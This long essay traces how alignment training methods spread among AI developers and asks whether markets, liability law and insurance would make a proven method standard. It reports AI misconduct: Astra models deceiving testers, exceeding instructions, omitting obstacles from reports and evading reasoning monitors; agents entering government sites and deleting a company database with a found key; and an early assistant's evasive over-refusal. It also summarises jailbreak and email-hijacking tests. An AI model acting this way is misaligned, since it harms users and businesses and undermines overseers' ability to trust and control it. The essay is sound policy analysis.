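A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which does not teach it to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3, its leading model at the time, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

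OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained a language model to imitate the examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score to any answer. If answer A scores *r* and answer B scores *s*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*s* − *r*)). That is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A is one point ahead. The language model then generated new answers, and OpenAI adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored higher.

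The result, InstructGPT, was a better product than GPT-3. Contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When a task required the model to stick to information in the request, InstructGPT made things up about half as often. The training also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, a drop known as an "alignment tax". OpenAI greatly reduced this drop by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training.

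The basic idea of training with human feedback was already public. Christiano and others had used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People also carried it between companies. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had moved to Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, by the time the paper appeared. Anthropic published its own version of the method a month later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the training improved results on almost all its language tests and was compatible with teaching a model to write code. The same year, DeepMind used human feedback to train GopherCite, a version of its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists GopherCite among the early examples.

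### Constitutional AI

When Anthropic trained its assistant on human feedback, contractors rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. As a result, the assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The method also required tens of thousands of human judgements, too many for anyone to read through to find out what the company was training for.

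*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements about harm with about ten written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. It may repeat this several times, drawing a principle at random each time. Anthropic then trains a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model gives two answers to each harmful request, and an AI picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, together with human judgements about helpfulness, train the reward model. The rest works like RLHF.

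Crowdworkers rated the new assistant less harmful than earlier ones that were equally helpful, and it explained its objections where the earlier ones had been evasive. The company could also change the assistant's rules without paying for new human judgements. It published the principles and prompts, so competitors had most of what they needed to try the method.

Google's first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), cites Anthropic's method and describes a loose adaptation that uses Google's content policies in place of the constitution. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the method where no outside tool could check the model's answers. DeepSeek had the model vote on its own answers, which, according to the report, greatly improved its results in subjective evaluations. Anthropic had developed the method to make an assistant harmless, but the DeepSeek passage is about improving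 answers in general and does not mention harm.

The method does not need a large laboratory either. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, reproduced it at Stanford with Llama 3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The training made the model less harmful but also less helpful, and its answers began to degenerate because it was learning from its own poor writing. A small developer can follow the published steps and still get a worse result than the company that wrote them.

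### Easier recipes in 2023

At first, few developers outside the leading companies could get RLHF to work reliably. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes stable training as still a puzzle and the cost of trial and error as a serious barrier. Its researchers released their code and reward models so that others would not have to start from nothing. In the same month, July 2023, Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 chat models and a long account of how it had trained them. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

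Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers proposed in May 2023, removed the hardest part of training models on human preferences by doing without a reward model or trial and error. Suppose training has made a language model *u* times as likely as before to give the answer people preferred, and *v* times as likely to give the one they rejected. DPO treats *u*^β/(*u*^β + *v*^β), where β is a constant, as the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer, and adjusts the model to bring this prediction closer to the choices people made. With β = 1, *u* = 3 and *v* = ½, the predicted probability is 86%. Meta named DPO among its training methods when it launched Llama 3 in April 2024.

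Chinese developers quickly adopted both RLHF and DPO. The company now called Z.ai named RLHF as a training method when it released ChatGLM-6B in March 2023. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes RLHF and a version of OpenAI's remedy for the alignment tax, including the warning that too much ordinary text prediction weakens the alignment. DeepSeek described its DPO training in the *DeepSeek LLM* paper of January 2024. Z.ai's *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) compares RLHF with DPO on the company's own models. It also reports that a DeepSeek model did better with DPO than without it on eight of nine scores in a test of Chinese-language assistants.

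For each company and method, the table gives the date of an early public document connecting the two, and the number of months from the method's publication to that document. For RLHF, the count starts from the InstructGPT paper. A company may have started using a method earlier, so the delays are upper limits. A dash means only that there is no date to give.

| Developer | RLHF | Constitutional AI | DPO |
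|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2022 (first) | – | – |
| Anthropic | April 2022 (1) | December 2022 (first) | – |
| Google DeepMind | 2022 (under 12) | December 2023 (12) | – |
| Meta | July 2023 (16) | – | April 2024 (11) |
| Alibaba | September 2023 (18) | – | – |
| Z.ai | March 2023 (12) | – | April 2024 (11) |
| DeepSeek | – | December 2024 (24) | January 2024 (8) |

xAI and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, are missing because both were founded in 2023, when RLHF was already standard, and a delay counted from 2022 would mean little for them.

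The delays also overstate how long companies took to copy the method once they wanted to. Few companies were selling chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from then, Z.ai took four months to adopt RLHF, Meta eight and Alibaba ten. Customers had seen how RLHF improved a chatbot, so every company that wanted to sell one needed it.

### Deliberative alignment and what followed

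The next large change depended on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described a way to teach these models the text of the company's safety rules. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples. It then gives the model requests together with the relevant rules and collects its reasoning and answers. It deletes the rules from the prompts before using these examples for training, so the model has to learn to recall them. A reward model that is given the rules picks the best examples and later scores the model's answers in a final round of reinforcement learning.

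In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter code how to take payments that the police cannot trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decodes the request, identifies the trick, reviews the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better at refusing disguised harmful requests than GPT-4o and the leading Anthropic and Google models of the time, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Refusing fewer harmless requests matters commercially because customers complain about undeserved refusals.

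OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model on a written specification of how it should behave. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, notes both similarities to and differences from Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Both methods start from written rules, but in the original version of Constitutional AI the rules only help to produce training examples, and the model being trained never studies them. By January 2025 DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so the main technical condition for copying OpenAI's method was in place within weeks. Outsiders cannot easily tell who has copied it, because in 2026 only two of nine large developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published such a specification.

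Since 2025, developers have put more of their effort into barriers around the model. Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, separate models that learn from written rules to screen requests and answers. OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also experimented with deliberately making Claude Opus 4.7 worse at cyberattacks during training. Customers gain nothing when a filter blocks an answer, and a security company may be worse off with a model that is weaker at hacking, so developers have less commercial reason to adopt these measures voluntarily than they had to adopt RLHF.

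### Safeguards that customers do not pay for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the most complete comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Most of the evidence was public, so a company that does careful work but doesn't publish it will get a poor grade. The index covers two costly practices particularly well. One is publishing a safety framework, which states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The other is testing for those abilities before release.

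| Company | Overall grade | Published safety framework | Tests for help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Detailed |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Detailed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Detailed |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Detailed |
| Z.ai | D− | No | No details |
| Alibaba | D− | No | None reported |
| xAI | F | Yes | Some, with no risk level assigned |
| DeepSeek | F | No | None reported |
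| Mistral | F | No | None reported |

The tests take a lot of expert time. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help out of Opus 4.7. OpenAI had already published dangerous-capability tests for o1, and it later compared GPT-5.5's answers about laboratory problems with those of people with doctorates. A developer may also have to do more work if its model does too well on a test. Meta found that its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology, and had to add safeguards before it could call the remaining risk moderate or lower.

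Every company in the table that sells a chatbot uses some form of preference training, but only five of the nine have a framework. That figure overstates voluntary spread, because the five published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Nationality is not the whole explanation either, since Mistral, which is French and subject to the European rules, came last.

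Retreats from some commitments have spread too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised in some form to pause if their models came close to certain red lines, but the institute's reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped the promise. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. If each company's standard depends on the others', one careless company can lower all of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

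The companies' grades were lowest for existential safety, the institute's term for plans and research on keeping control of much stronger AI. The highest grade in this area was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. This is the area closest to the problem of one developer solving alignment, and there was very little in it for other developers to copy.

### The safeguards in GLM-5.2

Grades for documents are weak evidence of how a model behaves. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June.

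For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed.

The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The tasks do not identify the user as a criminal, and a security engineer might make the same request.

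GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or calendar entry that an AI agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

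These results fit the pattern of the earlier years. Developers lose almost no sales by refusing users who say they plan to commit a crime, and they avoid bad publicity. Businesses will not use an agent that attackers can take over with an email. But refusing to build exploits or answer advanced biology questions turns away paying engineers and scientists, and the Chinese model was most permissive in these areas. Results from one company's model cannot prove that commercial incentives explain the pattern, since Z.ai may simply have spent less on the difficult cases.

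The comparison is also somewhat unequal because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any added filter, as a person who downloaded it might, whereas the American models had their developers' filters. This matches how people can use the models, but it does not isolate the effect of training. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

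Chinese models seem to have improved. In September 2025, the same centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The tests differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but GLM-5.2 refused most such requests even under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks.

### What Chinese law asks for

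Part of the gap between Chinese and American developers comes from the rules they face. China requires companies to register their algorithms, assess the security of a service before launch, label AI-generated content and make models refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. No binding national rule explicitly covers the risks that American frameworks address, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, although a government framework recommends testing for both. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they expect the state to set the standards. Its reviewers were more critical, and said that complete deference to the government as a strategy for very advanced AI was "complete passivity".

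Political censorship suggests that Chinese developers can control their models' answers when they have a strong reason to. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, the model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. Some of the difference may come from Chinese text in the model's training data, but a company that can shape its model's political answers in one language could presumably also shape its answers about pathogens.

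### How much refusals vary in late 2026

Nearly all developers now train their models to refuse some requests, but the results vary widely. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published its first safety ranking for agents (凤凰网, *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, 2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and tested each one five times on 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet connection. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%, and M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, in 44.2%.

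Attackers succeeded more often when they repeated a request. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five attempts for 68.3% of requests. If each attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of success, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model refused some requests consistently. Models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already acted once. Training a chatbot to refuse may therefore not be enough for an agent that can act before it replies.

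Arena has not yet tested closed models this way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers both open-weight and closed models, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold gap between two of the world's richest developers. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on an independent tracker.

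Such rankings might encourage developers to copy each other's safety training, because buyers can see which models fail. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts both harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, so a developer cannot score well by refusing everything. But the index tests only whether a model refuses the right requests, and an AI with hidden aims could do that as reliably as an aligned one.

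### What the history suggests about a method for stronger AI

Suppose the danger in the ten-developer example is spread evenly over four years, and the nine other developers adopt the leader's method after 18 months, about as long as Alibaba took to document RLHF. The chance of catastrophe is then 56%, compared with 9.6% if they adopt it at once. If the method spread more like the safety frameworks, so that six of the ten developers had it from the start and four never adopted it, the chance would be 61%.

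Both calculations assume that the danger begins on the day the leader finds the method. If the leader found it two years before anyone could build a dangerous system, a delay of 18 months would do no harm. If alignment has to be solved again for each generation of models, as Karnofsky expects, the leader would probably not have that head start.

A future method could well spread like RLHF if, as Aschenbrenner argued, companies cannot deploy a powerful AI without it. Deliberative alignment offers some support for this, since it gave OpenAI both fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* reports that one of the company's founders hopes the method will carry over to AGI and beyond.

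The reviewers of the safety index were much more doubtful. One noted that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides after conversations with chatbots, happened when alignment was in a sense working "too well", because the models flattered and obeyed their users. Another distrusted the written reasoning that OpenAI's method relies on, because it may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Developers may have been quick to copy methods that make an AI pleasing to people, but that is little evidence of how quickly they would copy one that made it safe when nobody could check.

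Safety training spread partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published their methods in enough detail for others to repeat, and people outside the companies released working code. If companies kept a more valuable method secret, expecting others to adopt it within a year or two would be too optimistic.

Counting adopters also exaggerates how much safety has spread. DeepSeek uses Constitutional AI and still got an F. Developers of open-weight models have had the same published techniques for years, but the best and worst models in Arena's test still differ by a factor of twelve. A developer that copied the steps carelessly, or used them mainly to make its answers more popular, might cut its risk much less than the ten-developer example assumes, yet believe it had matched the leader.

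Above all, the methods that spread fast had benefits that anyone could see within minutes of trying the model. A method that mattered only once an AI was strong enough to escape control would have no such visible benefit to attract adopters.

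## Whether markets, liability and insurance would make a proven method standard

Developers would need some other reason to adopt a method that did not visibly improve their products. Customers might refuse to buy from developers that don't use it, courts might make those developers pay for the harm they cause, or insurers might decline to cover them. These pressures work on ordinary products without officials approving each one, and together they have made boilers, ships and software safer.

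### What business customers ask for

Businesses ask AI suppliers about risk. When the Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they choose a supplier, expertise in AI came first at 52%, followed by data handling and privacy controls at 51% and price at 45%. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* of 306 executives also found that buyers rank security highly. These privacy and security priorities concern the customer's own data and systems, so a supplier can satisfy them without anyone having examined the model's deeper aims.

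Misbehaving agents have made customers more nervous. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which most British firms said a rogue agent had affected their business or customers, though each firm decided for itself what counted as "rogue". Firms have usually responded by restricting the agent, and Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes limits on how much agents may do alone. Security executives quoted in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) say that businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will be enough. Extra controls protect the customer that buys them, but they do not change the model, and they reduce the customer's reason to pay for a better-aligned one.

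Suppliers have mixed incentives to make AI safer. *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Gartner, found that technology chief executives ranked AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee advised them to build guardrails anyway, to reassure nervous buyers and close sales sooner. But better features also win customers. Supply Chain Dive reported that nearly half of enterprise buyers had switched software providers to get better AI.

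Customers can create a standard without a law. American software companies routinely pay for a SOC 2 audit, in which an accountant reports on their security controls, because large clients ask for one before they sign. Clients could demand alignment audits in the same way if auditors had a way to check alignment. An auditor can confirm that a company encrypts its data, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has hidden aims.

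### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI held back some of its own work in 2026. In August, it paused parts of its work on Astra, its newest model, because of the risk of cyberattacks. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model for that reason. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

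Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking with them. This fault was closely related to the model's selling point, as people expected a major improvement at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain explains that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

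The decision hurt OpenAI, since it came a day before the company's annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with restraint but argues that no private company should be making this decision. Jackson expects Google, SpaceXAI and Meta to have strong reasons to release their models despite safety concerns, because they are trying to catch up. Investors had also begun to react badly to talk of danger, which makes it less likely that OpenAI staged the cancellation to attract them.

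OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on the faults. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next Astra model, which it released that month. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the results. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also applied its strongest safeguards so far.

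OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 after finding it worse than GPT-6 Astra, then released a model that scored about the same as Astra. That isn't very reassuring, because on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, inventing identities to deceive developers and putting malicious code into open-source projects. Mowshowitz thinks even equal scores may mean that safety is declining, because a model that recognises tests can behave better in them than it does elsewhere.

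This case partly supports the market view, because a company with plenty to lose gave up a launch over an alignment failure and could tolerate the short delay. But customers would also have disliked the failure, and OpenAI's own tests had caught it. It is much less clear whether OpenAI would wait two years for a method whose benefits no customer could see, when pressure from competitors would be far greater. The episode also did not make any other developer adopt OpenAI's standard.

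### How a method becomes the standard of care

Liability could put pressure on developers whose customers don't. In most legal systems a person can sue for negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken (the "standard of care"), and thereby caused harm for which the law gives compensation.

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss, then omitting the precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose a proven alignment method costs a developer $500 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The method reduces the expected loss by $9 billion a year, far more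 than it costs, so a court applying Hand's test would find a developer that skipped it negligent.

An earlier case of Hand's, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), suggests that one developer could set the standard for the rest. Two tugboats towing coal barges lost them in a storm. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard a weather warning, but hardly any tug owners supplied radios. Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution that is worth its cost. By the same reasoning, if only one of ten developers used the method, the other nine could not cite common practice as an excuse.

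The radio was cheap, on open sale and obviously useful. An alignment method would also have to be available to other developers, since a court would hardly blame a company for failing to use a competitor's trade secret. Experts would have to testify that the method works and that it would have prevented the accident. Without such evidence, a developer can defend itself by pointing to what other developers do. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

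Published guidelines could supply that evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day GPT-6.1 was announced, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning. The eventual aim is a "safety case", a reasoned argument from evidence like those the nuclear and aviation industries prepare. OpenAI has also pledged to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support. If several companies followed such rules, a lawyer could ask in court why the defendant had not. Claimants could also use the rules against the company that wrote them, which may discourage it from being frank.

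### What courts and legislatures have done

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people harmed by AI prove fault. Courts could have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care caused the AI's harmful output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

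A revised Product Liability Directive survives, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including AI and other software. Victims must prove that a defect caused death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or loss of personal data, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts must presume a defect if a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If regulators ever required an alignment method, a developer that didn't use it would therefore start at a disadvantage in court.

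Even without such a rule, a proven method could weaken one of the directive's defences. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but a developer could hardly show that once researchers had published a reliable way to find hidden aims. However, the directive lets only individuals claim, so a hospital or city cannot recover its own losses, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

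American courts have started with cases about harm to the person using the chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company shortened its safety testing to release GPT-4o ahead of a rival. OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more suits against it followed in California that November.

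These cases make it expensive to release a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager, and they give developers a reason to look for that fault. They have done little to establish the standard of care, because settlements create no precedent. They also depend on an identifiable victim and a record of the conversation, and there might be neither if an AI quietly copied itself onto other people's computers.

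Companies cannot easily blame the machine either. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. But a court still has to divide the blame among people. Brinsa describes a coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that was working for PocketOS, a small software company. The agent ran into a login problem, found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database. Anthropic, Cursor, the cloud provider and PocketOS had each made some of the choices that led to the loss. When responsibility is this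 scattered, each company has less reason to pay for a better method.

### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that pays for accidents wants fewer of them. It can charge careful customers less, insist on precautions or refuse to cover customers who won't take them. The classic example is steam boilers, which often exploded in nineteenth-century America. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began to sell insurance with regular inspections by its own engineers. Owners who ignored an inspector risked losing their cover. Inspectors also gathered records of how boilers failed. After an explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote rules for boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that many states later adopted.

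Insurers have done something similar for computer security. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many stopped insuring companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. Insurers could likewise require a proven alignment method as a condition of cover, if their engineers could tell whether a developer was using it.

Boilers suited insurance well. Explosions were common enough for people to learn what caused them, an engineer could see a corroded plate, and one explosion did not cause others elsewhere. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) assesses AI against six criteria adapted from work by Baruch Berliner in 1982. Under these criteria, losses should, among other things, happen by chance, be independent of one another, be possible to estimate and have a limit.

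Of the conditions that make a risk insurable, AI falls furthest short on independent losses, because thousands of customers may rely on copies of the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss a year. If the losses are independent, it will usually pay between about $4 million and $16 million a year. If they all come from one flaw that affects every copy, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer has to keep $1 billion ready.

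### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have responded to this danger partly by excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for other kinds of liability cover. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. A specialist at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not the same mistake causing thousands of losses at once.

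Other policies never mention AI, so nobody knows what they cover until someone makes a claim. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes insurers struggling to decide whether an autonomous AI fits the usual definition of a cyberattacker, and who is liable when it causes a loss. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Zorz (2026) discusses related gaps with an insurance lawyer, including coverage for models whose performance fails gradually. Unlike a sudden accident, a gradual failure may have no single date on which to check whether a policy was in force.

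An insurance exclusion can encourage safety, since a company that has to bear its own losses has more reason to avoid them. But it also removes the insurer's checks on the company. Developers whose risks are hardest to judge are the most likely to have neither insurance nor outside checks, and if they are also short of money, bearing their own losses won't give them much reason to be careful.

Some insurers have begun to insure against AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for chatbot errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, which launched in 2025, combines insurance with a standard called AIUC-1. Outside auditors test a company's AI agents against the standard, for example by trying to make them leak data, invent facts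 or misuse their tools.

This is the closest parallel to the boiler inspector. But it mostly covers businesses that sell or use agents, and it looks for faults that show up in tests and cause ordinary claims. Underwriters have no record of losses from AIs with hidden aims, so they cannot price them. Cover for the leading developers was also small compared with the harms at issue. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, which would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

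### A company that cannot pay

All of these pressures weaken if the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, because a defendant without enough money cannot pay a court's judgment in full. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can lose at most $10 billion, or 1% of the damage, and the victims bear the rest.

By Hand's test, paying $500 million to remove 0.9 percentage points of yearly risk is easily justified because it saves society $9 billion a year on average. But the developer compares the cost with what it would have to pay itself.

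| Developer | Most it could pay | Yearly saving to the developer from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $9 billion |
| Worth $10 billion | $10 billion | $90 million |
| Worth $10 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
| Beyond any court's reach | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the first of these would buy the method for fear of a lawsuit. Buying it breaks even for a company worth about $56 billion. The leading American developers are worth more than that, so liability for a trillion-dollar disaster would give them a real reason to adopt the method. The table slightly overstates what they could pay, because market value isn't cash and much of it would vanish in the disaster that produced the claims.

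The smallest developers matter because a dangerous release need not cost much. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals may be impossible to trace and may have no assets to pay damages. Other developers are out of reach for political reasons, since an American claimant would have great difficulty collecting damages from a Chinese company with no property abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines this mismatch between AI harm that crosses borders and liability law that mostly doesn't. The EU's revised directive partly addresses it by making importers liable for foreign products, but a model that anyone can download free may have no importer.

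In the ten-developer example, suppose liability persuades the seven richest developers to adopt the method, but the other three are too poor or too far away for it to influence them. The chance of catastrophe is still 52%. If the catastrophe is extinction, every figure in the savings column falls to zero, even the trillion-dollar company's, because no claimant or court would be left. The company's owners would have other reasons to avoid extinction, but liability law wouldn't give them an additional one.

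### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, acknowledges this problem and proposes making developers pay before a disaster happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that developers of advanced AI should be liable for the harm it causes even if they were careful. When an AI causes a smaller harm that a court can deal with, and the same failure could have led to a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, the court should add punitive damages to cover that larger risk. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

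In the running example, the company worth $10 billion could not pay $990 billion of the damage from a trillion-dollar disaster. At a 1% yearly risk, that unpaid damage averages $9.9 billion a year. If the same underlying fault also causes about 100 ordinary accidents a year, each one should cost the company an extra $99 million. A method that cuts the risk to 0.1% would cut these extra costs to about $1 billion a year. So the company, while still solvent, would save almost $9 billion a year by spending $500 million on the method.

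*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to this use of punitive damages. It would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and in the example a $1 million accident would bring punitive damages 99 times as large. Smaller accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe may also be hard to find. And the amount would depend on each jury's estimate of an extremely uncertain risk, so it would give developers only a rough indication of what to fix.

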